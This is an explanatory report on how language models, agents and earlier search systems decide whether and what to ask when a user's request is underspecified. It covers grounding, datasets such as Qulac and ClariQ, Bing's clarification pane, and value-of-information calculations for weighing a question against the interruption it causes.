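# Language models that ask clarifying questions to learn what users want

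## What is a clarifying question, and why do requests need one?

A clarifying question is one that a computer system asks, before or while it acts, to find out what its user wants. This report mostly covers language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the software agents and robots that developers build on them. People leave things out when they ask for something, including when they ask an AI system. A system that receives an incomplete request can guess the rest, say what it is assuming, or ask.

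Suppose a user asks an agent with access to her company's files for "the quarterly report". She doesn't say whether she means fiscal quarters, which follow the company's accounting year, or calendar quarters. She also doesn't say whether the board or her own team will read it. That leaves four possible reports, and three of them wouldn't be the one she wants, even if every figure were accurate.

### How people check that they have understood each other

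People run into this problem all day and mostly solve it without noticing. Linguists call the solution grounding, and the standard account is Clark and Brennan's *Grounding in Communication* (1991). In one of their transcripts, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara replies "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and she then answers no. Clark and Brennan argue that Alan hadn't succeeded in asking his question until they had cleared this up. In their model, a contribution to a conversation has a presentation phase, in which one person says something, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it, such as a nod or a sensible reply.

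How much evidence of understanding people want depends on what they are doing. A speaker and listener stop checking once both believe they understand each other well enough for their current purposes. People don't usually repeat gossip back to check it, but callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time.

Clark and Brennan also hold that people try to minimise their combined effort, which is a decent justification for a user typing only three words. A sloppy request followed by a quick check can take the pair less effort than a perfect request would. But the time and effort a check takes depend on the medium. Face to face, a raised eyebrow is enough, while an email may mean a day's wait. I think an agent that works alone for an hour while its user is in a meeting is closer to the email case.

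People also ask for clarification infrequently. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a count of 418 clarification requests in 11,800 turns of transcribed British conversation, about 3.5%, and a range of 3–6% from other work. An assistant that queried every request would ask far more often than people do.

It is hard to tell whether current assistants ask too little by this standard. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, labelled the turns in logs of people talking to chatbots. Users made clarifying moves in 6% of their turns and the chatbots in 2%, but in a comparison set where humans played the assistant, they also clarified in only 2% of turns. The clearer differences were that the chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, against 5% for the human assistants,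 and rarely asked follow-up questions, which the human assistants did ask. The annotators had trouble telling follow-ups from clarifications, so part of the gap in follow-ups may be a gap in clarifying questions.

### Language models, agents and simulated users

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of the phrase "so long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, and "wasn't" almost nothing. To produce text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A model answers questions because answers tend to follow questions in the text it learned from. A clarifying question is also a possible continuation, and the model produces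 one only if training has made it likely enough.

Developers then adjust those probabilities using human ratings. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the procedure, people look at two outputs for the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the outputs people chose, and the developers train the language model to earn high scores. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers output y₁ to output y₂ on prompt x:

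P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. If raters compare single replies, they can easily prefer a finished report to a question, which is one reason trained models tend to guess.

An agent is a language model that takes actions as well as producing text. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) describes an agent as starting with a goal in ordinary language. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the contents of a web page or a file, and chooses an action based on the goal and everything that has happened so far. A small early mistake can affect all the later steps. If the agent wrongly assumes calendar quarters when it opens the first spreadsheet,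 every later total and chart will use them too.

Much of the research on clarifying questions relies on simulated users, because real ones are slow and expensive and nobody can look up what they truly wanted. A simulated user is a language model that is given a hidden intent and told to answer questions as a user would. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) takes a complete task, deletes part of it, and gives the rest to an agent. The simulated user has the full version, answers questions about the deleted part, and tells the agent to use its best judgement on everything else. This makes scoring easy, but it assumes a user who always replies and knows the answer.

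### Why requests fall short

In the broad sense, an underspecified request doesn't give enough information to tell which of several results the user wants. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. Pu and colleagues, for instance, reserve it for missing information and treat ambiguous wording as a separate problem. The distinction is useful because the two problems have different remedies.

Sometimes the words in a request have more than one meaning. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) treats ambiguity as a property of language, while underspecification arises between a request and its context. "Quarterly" is a borderline case, because people agree that a quarter is three months but disagree about when it starts. The taxonomy in *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) has a category for such cases, where the general meaning is clear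 but the interpretation depends on the perspective or the level of detail. A question that names both readings usually resolves the ambiguity, since the user already knows which one she meant.

In other cases the words are clear but a detail is missing. The phrase "the quarterly report" is clear, but the user didn't mention that the readers would be the board. Pu and colleagues sort such gaps by whether the agent lacks the goal, a constraint, an input or the context. For example, "List top customers" omits the constraint that defines "top", and "use the latest dataset" omits where the input is.

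In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what real users omit from their requests, using two weeks of logs from three junior researchers. The researchers were using a deep research agent, a system that searches over many steps and writes a long report with citations. The study selected conversations in which a researcher had rephrased the request after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final version contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45% lacked scope (such as a time period or place), 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. The sample is tiny, and selecting conversations with rephrased requests made it almost certain that gaps would be found, so the study is better evidence of what users omit than of how often they omit it.

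The hardest case is a user who hasn't decided what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who asks for a personal essay in "a unique tone" but can't say what kind of tone. The user works out that the essay should be revealing but restrained only after reading one draft that is too emotional and another that is too distant. The paper models this as a set of requirements that grows during the conversation, where users can state only the requirements they have already discovered. For example, someone who wants a poem about a pet, but hasn't yet realised that she wants a cat, can't answer "what type of pet?", but showing her a poem about a cat might help her realise it.

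Our report-writing manager could be in the same position when deciding whether the report should explain a bad quarter or just present it. Kim and colleagues assume that users already lean one way and only need to find out which. They acknowledge that some users may not lean either way at first, and an assistant then has more influence over what those users end up wanting.

### Doubt about intent and doubt about facts

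An agent writing the quarterly report may also be unsure what September's revenue was. Asking the user which quarters she means won't resolve that, so unless she happens to know the figure, the agent has to find the ledger. Matsnev similarly separates doubt about the request from doubt about the next action, two kinds of doubt that a single confidence score mixes. An agent asked to "find me a shirt" may hesitate because the shop has hundreds of similar shirts, in which case it should take care, or because the user gave no size or colour, in which case it should ask.

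Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, express the part that comes from intent with a formula. For a finite list of possible tasks t, it reads:

P(y | x) = Σₜ P(y | t) · P(t | x)

The probability of an output y given the request x depends on how likely each task is given the request, and how likely the output is given that task. Suppose the agent assigns a 70% probability to the user meaning fiscal quarters and, independently, a 60% probability to the report being for the board. Its best guess, a fiscal report for the board, then has a 42% chance of being right, even if it can write all four reports flawlessly. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that more training data cannot eliminate this kind of uncertainty, because the missing information is with the user. Training could still improve the guess by teaching the model what most people in her position mean.

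When a model misunderstands what a user wants, the mistake is also hard to spot. Wen and colleagues removed details from benchmark questions and gave both versions to three research agents. Answers to the shortened questions met the original needs less well, particularly when scope or technical terms were removed. But for the two agents whose citations they checked, the share of cited documents that supported the claims did not change significantly. A user who checks the sources could find that they support the report's claims and easily miss that the report answers a different question.

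Whether a missing detail concerns intent or fact doesn't always determine whether the user can supply it. A patient knows her own symptoms, and *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on medical problems where the missing items are facts of that sort. But Kirchhof and colleagues point out that the user may not know the missing detail either, as when the manager doesn't know when her company's fiscal year begins.

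### What a system can do about it

Guessing takes the least effort, and it often works. Huang and colleagues report that on MediQ, a medical benchmark, a mid-sized model gets roughly 60–70% of cases right from the incomplete information alone. Stating an assumption ("I have used fiscal quarters") takes little more effort and gives the user a chance to object. The agent can also look the answer up. If the last four board reports all used fiscal quarters, it has little left to ask. Or it can decline to go on until it knows more, which may be sensible before it emails the board. Some systems try to cover every reading in one long answer, which leaves the user to sort through them.

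According to *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), adding retrieved documents makes models less likely to ask for clarification, whether or not the question is ambiguous. Yet even many documents about the company's revenue can contain nothing about who the report is for.

A system that can ask clarifying questions has to decide whether to ask one. According to Pu and colleagues, asking breaks the user's concentration and delays the work, and asking too many questions erodes trust. A question is worth asking when the expected improvement in the result outweighs these drawbacks.

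To identify what to ask, Huang and colleagues define the smallest set of unknowns whose values would settle the answer, whatever those values are. For the quarterly report, that set is the type of quarter and the readership, and a question about chart colours would resolve neither. Kirchhof and colleagues add that a model may ask a question the user has already answered because its training data contained that question in similar situations.

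A model can ask about the same gap in different ways. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a model ask open questions, ask yes-or-no questions, or invent examples for the user to judge. An open question such as "Who is this for?" invites details the model didn't think to ask about, but a yes-or-no question such as "Is this for the board?" is quicker to answer. If the user is undecided, showing them two sample opening pages may work better than either question.

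The remaining problem is when to ask. A question at the start can prevent an hour of wasted work, but some gaps become visible only after the agent opens the files and finds, for example, that the fiscal year starts in February. The order of questions also matters. In Huang and colleagues' tasks where one answer determines which question is relevant next, models that asked in the wrong order did worse even when they eventually collected everything they needed. The models also often stopped asking too soon.

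## How did search systems ask clarifying questions before large language models?

Search software was already asking its users questions in 1987, when Croft and Thompson built I³R, a program that acted as a go-between for the searcher and a collection of documents. Interest in such systems revived in the late 2010s, largely because of voice assistants.

Search queries are short, so they usually fit several intents. Someone who types "dinosaur" might want books or pictures. Search engines handled this fairly well by filling the first page with results for several intents and letting the user pick. A voice assistant can't do that, because it often reads out only one result. If it picks the wrong one, the user has to start again. Chatbots have since replaced many result lists with one written answer, which creates a milder form of the same problem.

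### Qulac: choosing a question from a list

*Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi, Crestani and colleagues, 2019) introduced Qulac, a dataset for measuring how much a clarifying question helps. Qulac started from 198 queries from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine competitions. Of these, 57 were ambiguous and 141 named one subject with several aspects. TREC had already listed 762 possible intents behind the queries and marked which web pages satisfied each intent.

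Crowdworkers then played the assistant. Each looked up a query in a search engine, scanned three pages of results and wrote six questions about what the user might want. Two experts removed bad questions and duplicates, and added questions for intents that still needed one. Other workers played the user. They saw a query, one intent and one question, and wrote the answer a person with that intent would give. This produced 2,639 questions and 10,277 question-answer pairs, but no real conversations. Writing the questions took nearly ten times as much effort as answering them, which made it expensive to pair two workers in one conversation. Researchers now often use simulated users instead.

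The system itself didn't write anything. It searched the collection for suitable questions using BERT, an early language model, to estimate whether a question belonged with a query. Matching by shared words works badly here, since "Would you like to see some pictures?" is a sensible response to "dinosaur" and has no word in common with it. A second network then chose one question, based on the query, the conversation so far and the documents that the question would bring up. Once the user had answered, the system searched again with a mixture of old and new words:

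p(w) = α · p(w | query) + (1 − α) · p(w | questions and answers)

Here p(w) is the weight of word w in the new search, and α sets how much the original query still counts.

Asking the best available question raised the share of searches that put a relevant page first from 19% to 50%. This is an upper limit, because the researchers found the best question by trying all of them with the answers already known. The trained selector produced a much smaller gain, improving the results for 45% of intents and making them worse for 19%.

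Some of the losses came from the search method. For the query "dog heat", the system asked about caring for a dog during heat, and the worker replied that she wanted to know what happens when a dog is too hot. The search results got much worse, perhaps because her answer shared too few words with the relevant pages. A current language model would easily understand that answer.

### ClariQ: deciding whether to ask at all

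Every query in Qulac needed clarification, so the system never had to decide whether to ask. *ConvAI3* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020) added that decision in a public competition called ClariQ. Annotators rewrote search queries as conversational requests and scored each one's need for clarification from 1 (none) to 4 (impossible to answer without it). "What is average charitable donation?" got a 1, and "I'm looking for information on worm" got a 4.

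Two annotators usually agreed on the score (Cohen's kappa was 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Classifiers did less well at predicting it. Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues (2021) trained three in *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions*, and the best reached an F1 score of 0.61 (out of 1) on new topics. The labels also measure only how vague a request is, not whether a question is worth asking. Rao and Daumé had already begun ranking questions by the expected value of their answers in 2018.

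Choosing the question was harder still. The table gives the share of searches that ranked a relevant page first, on topics the selectors hadn't seen in training. The Qulac figures include conversations with earlier questions, so the ceiling is lower than 50%.

| Question asked | Qulac | ClariQ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst available | 15% | 0% |
| None | 18% | 23% |
| Chosen by the best trained selector | 27% | 25% |
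| Best available | 38% | 43% |

In ClariQ, the trained selectors did barely better than asking no question. On another measure, which averages 1/rank for the first relevant page, all six selection methods did slightly worse than asking no question. One likely reason the results differ between the datasets is that Qulac's selector chose among questions written for the given query, while ClariQ's had to search the questions for every topic.

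In the competition's second stage, people talked to the systems and rated each reply for relevance and naturalness. The organisers included naturalness because they didn't want conversations to become a series of guesses. If someone mentions Zurich zoo, a system could ask whether she wants to know how many elephants it has. The guess may be right, but few people would want a whole conversation like that. Systems also had to balance the risk of asking too many questions against the risk of giving irrelevant answers. Today a single language model can both decide whether to ask a question and write it.

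### Clickable questions in Bing

Meanwhile, Microsoft began testing clarifying questions on real searchers through a "clarification pane" that its search engine, Bing, showed for some queries. *MIMICS* (2020), a Microsoft dataset built from the pane, describes it as a question with up to five clickable answers, placed between the search bar and the results.

Search systems took the suggested answers to their clarifying questions from the words other users had added to their searches. If many users search for "running shoes" and then for "running shoes for women", "women" is probably a useful option. *Generating Clarifying Questions for Information Retrieval* (Zamani, Dumais and colleagues, 2020) used more than 1.6 billion pairs of successive queries from Bing's logs to estimate how likely each added phrase was.

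Their simplest method put these phrases into a template. If more than 70% of the additions were of one type, the system asked "What [type] are you looking for?" If the additions concerned age or gender and the query named a product, it asked "Who are you shopping for?" If no more specific question fit, it asked "What do you want to know about [query]?"

The researchers then trained a neural network on questions the templates had produced, and trained a second version with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for options that covered the likely intents. Human annotators rated 28% of the template questions good, compared with 33% of the first network's questions and 38% of the second's. They rated almost all the others fair.

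A one-week experiment tested whether the question itself mattered. One group of 2.5 million users saw a question above the options, and another saw the fixed line "select one to refine your search". The question drew 49% more clicks. Since both groups had options to click, this is evidence that people respond to a question, but it doesn't show whether the pane helped them find better pages.

*Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (Zamani, Mitra and colleagues, 2020) later analysed 74.6 million appearances of the pane. The all-purpose "What would you like to know about…?" was the most common question, but it drew relatively few clicks. Specific questions such as "Who are you shopping for?" had much higher click rates, and rates differed by as much as 500% between templates. The number of options hardly affected the click rate. These rates are relative to the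 average, so we can't tell from them how many people ignored the pane.

The clicks also seem to contradict Qulac, where clarification helped most with short queries and ambiguous ones. In Bing, panes drew more clicks on longer queries, and about twice as many on queries about one subject with several aspects as on ambiguous queries. Zamani, Mitra and colleagues suggest that one meaning of an ambiguous query usually dominates and that the top results already cover it, so most users skip the pane. Qulac counted each listed intent separately, however rare. Both results can therefore be right, because a question may greatly help the few people with an unusual intent while everyone else ignores it. These click rates are a poor guide to voice assistants, whose users have no result list to skip to.

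Sessions in which people used the pane showed 16.6% less dissatisfaction than Bing sessions overall, judging by how often users left a page quickly or rephrased their query. The researchers didn't consider this comparison fully representative, because those users had chosen to click and Bing shows no pane for many queries. Clicks also depend partly on layout. When Bing swapped two neighbouring options in a list of three, the same option got more clicks in the left-hand position in 56–58% of cases.

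*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes successors to the pane, assistants that ask clarifying questions before they write an answer. Some of them still offer options to click.

### What a poor question does to a search

Before the large experiment, Zamani, Dumais and colleagues interviewed five people who had tried the pane. None thought an irrelevant question had spoiled the search, and one compared such a question to an odd shopping recommendation. The results of two later laboratory studies were less reassuring.

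Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2023) found in *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* that good questions improved both search performance and satisfaction. Poor and middling questions did enough harm that it may be better to let people search without any questions.

The second study looked at what happens when one question follows another. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Asking Clarifying Questions*, recruited 89 people and offered them four web-search tasks on a page modelled on Bing. One task was to gather information for a holiday in Bellevue, Washington. Participants bookmarked the pages they found relevant and then rated their experience. The researchers had written six questions per task, and kept only questions that experts and pilot users had put in the same quality category. For the Bellevue task, the categories looked like this:

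- **Good:** "Which Bellevue are you interested in?", with the city in Washington among the options.
- **Middling:** "Do you need information about Bellevue in Nebraska?"
- **Poor:** "What would you like to know about Bellevue Hospital Center in New York?"

Poor clarifying questions led to worse searches and less satisfied users, though a good question afterwards partly offset these effects. People who saw a poor question explored the results more thoroughly if they had seen a good one before it. When the system showed only good questions, instead of always showing one, people found more of what they needed in less time and were happier with the search.

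Zamani, Dumais and colleagues think Microsoft's interviewees minded so little because the search results beneath the pane were strong, though there were only five interviewees. Zou, Sun and colleagues used ChatNoir, an engine that searches web pages collected in 2009 and 2012, so their participants may have had weaker results to fall back on. If the laboratory findings do carry over to commercial search, they are a concern for Bing's pane. In a sample of 2,000 queries, annotators rated only 6% of panes good and 87% fair, mostly because they could think of an intent that the options left out.

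The advice to show only good questions is also hard to apply because a real system has to judge its questions without knowing the user's intent. The question about the hospital is poor because the researchers had told participants to look up a city in Washington. Someone visiting a patient in New York might find it excellent. Zou, Sun and colleagues partly addressed this problem by training a model to predict from users' behaviour which questions to show.

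### What language models changed

The older systems needed either people to write the questions or huge logs of earlier searches. A large language model can write a question for a query that nobody has typed before. *AGENT-CQ* (Siro, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested how good such questions are, using queries from ClariQ. GPT-4, a model from 2023, wrote questions at several temperatures (settings that control how varied a model's output is). It then scored its own questions for relevance and for how much they would clarify, and the ten best were kept. GPT-3.5, an older model, simulated a user who answered them.

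Thirty crowdworkers ranked questions from five sources by quality and put the human-written ones last, at an average rank of about four out of five. Three GPT-4o judges, instructed to be strict, typical and lenient respectively, also put the human-written questions last, scoring them 4.2 out of 10 for usefulness, against 8.4 for GPT-4's varied questions. The agreement matters because a model might score model-written questions higher regardless of their quality.

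Siro and colleagues then added each question and its simulated answer to the original query and searched again with four ranking methods. The scores below are nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant pages are nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Ranking method | Human questions | GPT-4, single prompt | GPT-4, varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 0.280 | 0.276 | 0.298 |
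| BERT | 0.385 | 0.462 | 0.498 |
| T5 | 0.629 | 0.701 | 0.701 |
| Llama | 0.622 | 0.693 | 0.704 |

GPT-4's varied questions scored higher than the human ones with every method, though only slightly higher with word matching. That small lead nearly disappears if people also answer the human questions, which raises the score for those questions to 0.296.

Better clarification may not explain the whole gain. About 73% of the varied questions were multiple choice, compared with 10% of the human ones, most of which asked for a yes or no. A multiple-choice question lists several possible intents, and its words become part of the new search whatever the user replies. The exact figures also need some caution, because in most rows the paper's average of 1/rank is lower than its share of searches with a relevant page in first place, which is impossible if both use the same relevance judgements.

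GPT-4's questions also take more effort to read. They averaged 16 words at a ninth-grade reading level, while the human questions averaged 10 words at a fifth-grade level. That could be a drawback for a voice assistant, but the experiments involved no live searchers, so they didn't measure how much the questions interrupted people. The difference in length was larger when Siro and colleagues tested ShARC, a set of questions about eligibility under official rules, where GPT-5.1 averaged 21 words per question and people averaged 9. The model judges again preferred the longer questions.

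## When is a question worth the interruption?

Decision theorists calculate whether a question is worth asking by comparing its value of information with the time, effort and delay it imposes on the user. The value of information is how much better the expected result is if the system waits for an answer before acting than if it acts at once.

### The rule and a worked example

Suppose the agent already knows that the board will read "the quarterly report" the manager asked for. The only doubt is whether she means fiscal or calendar quarters, and the agent gives fiscal a probability of 0.7. The right report would save her 10 minutes. The wrong one would waste 20 minutes of her time, because she would have to spot the mistake and get the report redone.

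If the agent writes the fiscal report now, it will save her an expected 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 minute. If it asks first, it will write the right report whatever she answers and save her 10 minutes. The answer is worth the 9-minute difference, so the agent should ask unless the question would take more than 9 minutes of her time.

In general, the value of a question q is:

VoI(q) = Σₐ P(a | q) · max_y E[U(y) | a] − max_y E[U(y)]

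The agent should ask if VoI(q) > c. The terms are:

- **U(y)** is how good the result of action y would be for the user, here in minutes saved.
- **E[U(y)]** is the average of U(y) over everything the user might mean, weighted by probability. E[U(y) | a] is the same average once answer a has changed those probabilities.
- **max_y** picks the best available action. One option is to do nothing, which is worth 0 here.
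- **P(a | q)** is the probability that the user will give answer a.
- **c** is the interruption cost, in the same units as U.

If a request has two possible readings and guessing is better than doing nothing, the value of asking is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, multiplied by the difference in value between a right result and a wrong one. The table shows how this value changes with the agent's confidence and the stakes.

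| Probability of the likelier reading | Cost of a mistake | Value of acting now | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 minutes | 1 minute | 9 minutes |
| 0.95 | 20 minutes | 8.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 0.7 | 2 minutes | 6.4 minutes | 3.6 minutes |

A simpler policy is to ask whenever confidence falls below a fixed level, such as 90%. The formula's threshold instead rises with the stakes. If a question takes 2 minutes of the manager's time, the agent should ask below 93% confidence when a mistake wastes 20 minutes, and below 83% when it wastes 2.

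How much harm a mistake does depends largely on how easily someone can reverse it. If the manager can switch the report to calendar quarters with one click, the agent may as well guess. If the agent is about to email the report to the board, it should probably ask. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an agent called REVOIR that weighs asking first against acting and being corrected. They tested it on ambiguous factual questions with a simulated user. When the user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions, and the total of questions and corrections also fell. The other methods they tested needed more of both.

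People roughly follow the rule too. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 people scenarios such as a customer asking a bartender "What drinks do you have?" The bartender could list everything, list only one kind of drink, or ask what the customer wanted. When the list was long, participants asked more often if they couldn't tell which kind the customer would prefer. When it was short, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, and they tended to list everything.

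In a second experiment, about 120 people rated how likely they would be to ask before following an instruction. A little uncertainty about what the speaker meant raised the rating by about 20 points out of 100. More serious consequences for a mistake added only about 4 points, which seems low given that the mistakes included both opening the wrong kitchen cabinet and breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

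### Information that changes nothing

A question can be informative and still not be worth asking. Suppose the company's fiscal year starts on 1 January. Fiscal and calendar quarters are then identical, so the agent will write the same report whatever the manager answers. Her answer would carry about 0.88 bits of information (a coin toss carries 1) but wouldn't save her any time.

A less informative answer can also be worth more. If the agent is 95% sure it has read the request correctly but a mistake would cost 150 minutes, the answer carries only 0.29 bits but is worth 8 minutes. In the last row of the table above, an answer with three times as much information is worth less than half as much. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. An assistant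 could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. Both answers fill a gap, but if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove that the value of a question is never negative before subtracting any penalty for asking it. The agent can always do what it would have done without asking, and the answer may lead it to a better choice. If no answer would change what it does, the value is zero. The proof assumes that the agent updates its probabilities correctly and that the question changes only what the agent knows. Real questions can violate the second assumption. In the laboratory studies of web search, for example, poor questions made people search less well.

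Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a second version of REVOIR that differed only in choosing questions by information gain instead of value. A third agent asked questions until its uncertainty fell below a set level. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, both alternatives answered about as accurately as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions, so the benefit of calculating value on this task was mostly fewer interruptions.

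### From email to StackExchange

The idea is much older than language models. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied similar reasoning to office software. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can take the next step. Two of the paper's twelve principles are that software should be able to ask about a user's goals when it is unsure, taking into account how much a needless question would bother them, and that designers should make wrong guesses do as little harm as possible.

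Horvitz's example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something, using a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Each option had one utility if the user wanted to schedule something and another if they didn't. These made-up numbers show how the choice works:

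| LookOut's action | User wants to schedule | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Fill in an appointment | 1 | 0 |

With these utilities, doing nothing is best when the probability is below 40%, and filling in the appointment is best when it is above 75%. In between, LookOut should ask. The thresholds shift with the user's attention, since an unwanted interruption does more harm when someone is concentrating on another task. Users could set the utilities themselves or just the two thresholds.

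LookOut had only one thing to ask about, so Horvitz could treat the value of asking as given. Choosing among several questions requires predicting what the user might answer. Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, trained neural networks to make that prediction using posts from StackExchange, a group of websites where people ask technical questions and others often reply with a question. If someone needs help with an Ubuntu computer, "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. Asking whether they run one exact version on one exact type of processor is a bad one, because a "no" would rule out only that combination.

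Rao and Daumé scored each question with this formula:

EVPI(q | post) = Σₐ P(a | post, q) · U(post + a)

EVPI stands for expected value of perfect information. One network estimated how likely each answer was, and another estimated how complete the post would be with that answer added. The formula leaves out the value of acting now and the burden of interrupting the user. These omissions don't change the ranking if every question is equally burdensome, but without those terms the formula can't determine whether to ask at all.

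The researchers collected about 77,000 sets of a post, a question and an answer. For each post, the system ranked ten questions that people had asked about that post or similar ones. Ten technical experts, working in pairs, judged the questions for 500 posts. They agreed little on the single best question (Cohen's kappa was 0.15) but more on which questions were reasonable (0.58).

In 27.7% of cases, the system's top choice was a question that at least one expert had called the best. The figure was 25.2% for a network with the same information but no expected-value calculation, and 17.5% for random choice. When Rao and Daumé removed the question that someone had originally asked about the post, the differences between the neural networks were no longer statistically significant. This may be partly because the utility network had learned to give high scores to the original question and its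 answer. Rao and Daumé had no measure of whether an answer helped anyone solve the problem.

### Estimating the value with a language model

A language model can estimate every term in the formula without special training. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model first assigns a probability to each thing the user might want. It then proposes a few yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions and predicts how a user with each possible intent would answer them. For each predicted answer, the model re-estimates the probabilities, and the agent calculates how good its best action would then be. If the benefit of the most valuable question outweighs the burden on the user, the agent asks it and repeats the process; otherwise, it acts.

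Dong and colleagues chose a fixed number of points to deduct for each question. In their guessing games, naming the right animal earned 1 point and diagnosing the right disease earned 10, while the deduction was usually 0.01 or 0.05. They also tested the method on choosing flights and on shopping from requests with details removed. They compared it with agents that kept asking until the model's stated confidence reached 50%, 70% or 90%. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, after these deductions.

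| Task | Cost per question | Best confidence threshold | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing games | 0.01 | 11.49 | 14.14 |
| Guessing games | 0.05 | 7.84 | 9.07 |
| Flights | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| Flights | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Shopping | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shopping | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The method did clearly better than a threshold in the games and on flights, but no better in shopping. Dong and colleagues report that it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, by up to 1.36 points. When the penalty for asking was low, an agent that always used its full allowance of questions did better in the games, scoring 14.40. (The scores for the games seem to combine ten animal games with one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20.) But unlike the other methods, this one didn't need someone to find the right setting for each task and penalty.

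Two games show where the difference comes from. The agent with a 90% threshold asked a patient nine questions and gave the wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information agent asked 13 and got it right. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent correctly guessed an alpaca after eight questions, when the model was only 55% confident. The threshold agent asked 17 questions before making the same guess. The researchers picked these games as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

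REVOIR estimates value in a similar way, but its penalty for a message depends on length. Users say how many words they are willing to read and write per message. Messages within that limit aren't penalized, and the penalty for longer ones grows the further they exceed it. For a test on simulated cooking tasks, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues instead used a very small fixed penalty per question. When given other users' preferences as examples, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the user's hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions on those tasks, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, it satisfied 50–52%.

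### Nobody knows what an interruption costs

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the penalty for asking a question. A real agent has to estimate how much each question burdens the user, and a fixed amount per question is a crude estimate. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that adds 1 point for each question, up to 1 more if it is hard to read, and up to 1 more if it isn't worth asking (for example, because the user has already answered it). A language model does the scoring.

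Two annotators then compared pairs of conversations that contained the same number of questions. Leaving out ties, they found the conversation with the higher score more tiring 75% of the time. Almost all of this agreement came from whether the questions were worth asking. The questions' total length predicted the annotators' choices barely better than chance, which is evidence against using length to measure how much a question burdens the user. However, the annotators were reading other people's conversations, and might have felt differently about answering the questions themselves.

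Even a perfect measure of effort wouldn't settle how much effort a better result is worth. In simulated customer-service tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared agents that could ask as often as they liked with agents limited to three questions. The two would suit a user equally well if that user would give up about two points of task score (out of 100) to avoid one unit of effort. Users who would give up more are better served by the limit, and those who would give up less by unlimited questions. When an agent first interacts with a user, that user's preference is unknown.

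How much a question burdens the user also depends on what else they have to answer. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled one person overseeing several agents, each of which could also search existing records for the missing detail. They assigned separate costs to notifying the person, answering and waiting.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, agent A has an urgent task and will probably find its answer in the records. Agent B's task is less urgent, but its records probably won't help. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If agent C is also waiting with a question only the person can answer, the person should start with B, because A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving the person free for C. Since the best order for A and B depends on whether C is waiting, no score calculated for each agent separately can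 always give the right order. They instead estimated how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, this reduced total costs by 18–31% on average compared with three standard rules. Using their method requires knowing the costs and the chance that a search will succeed.

### Guessed values and short foresight

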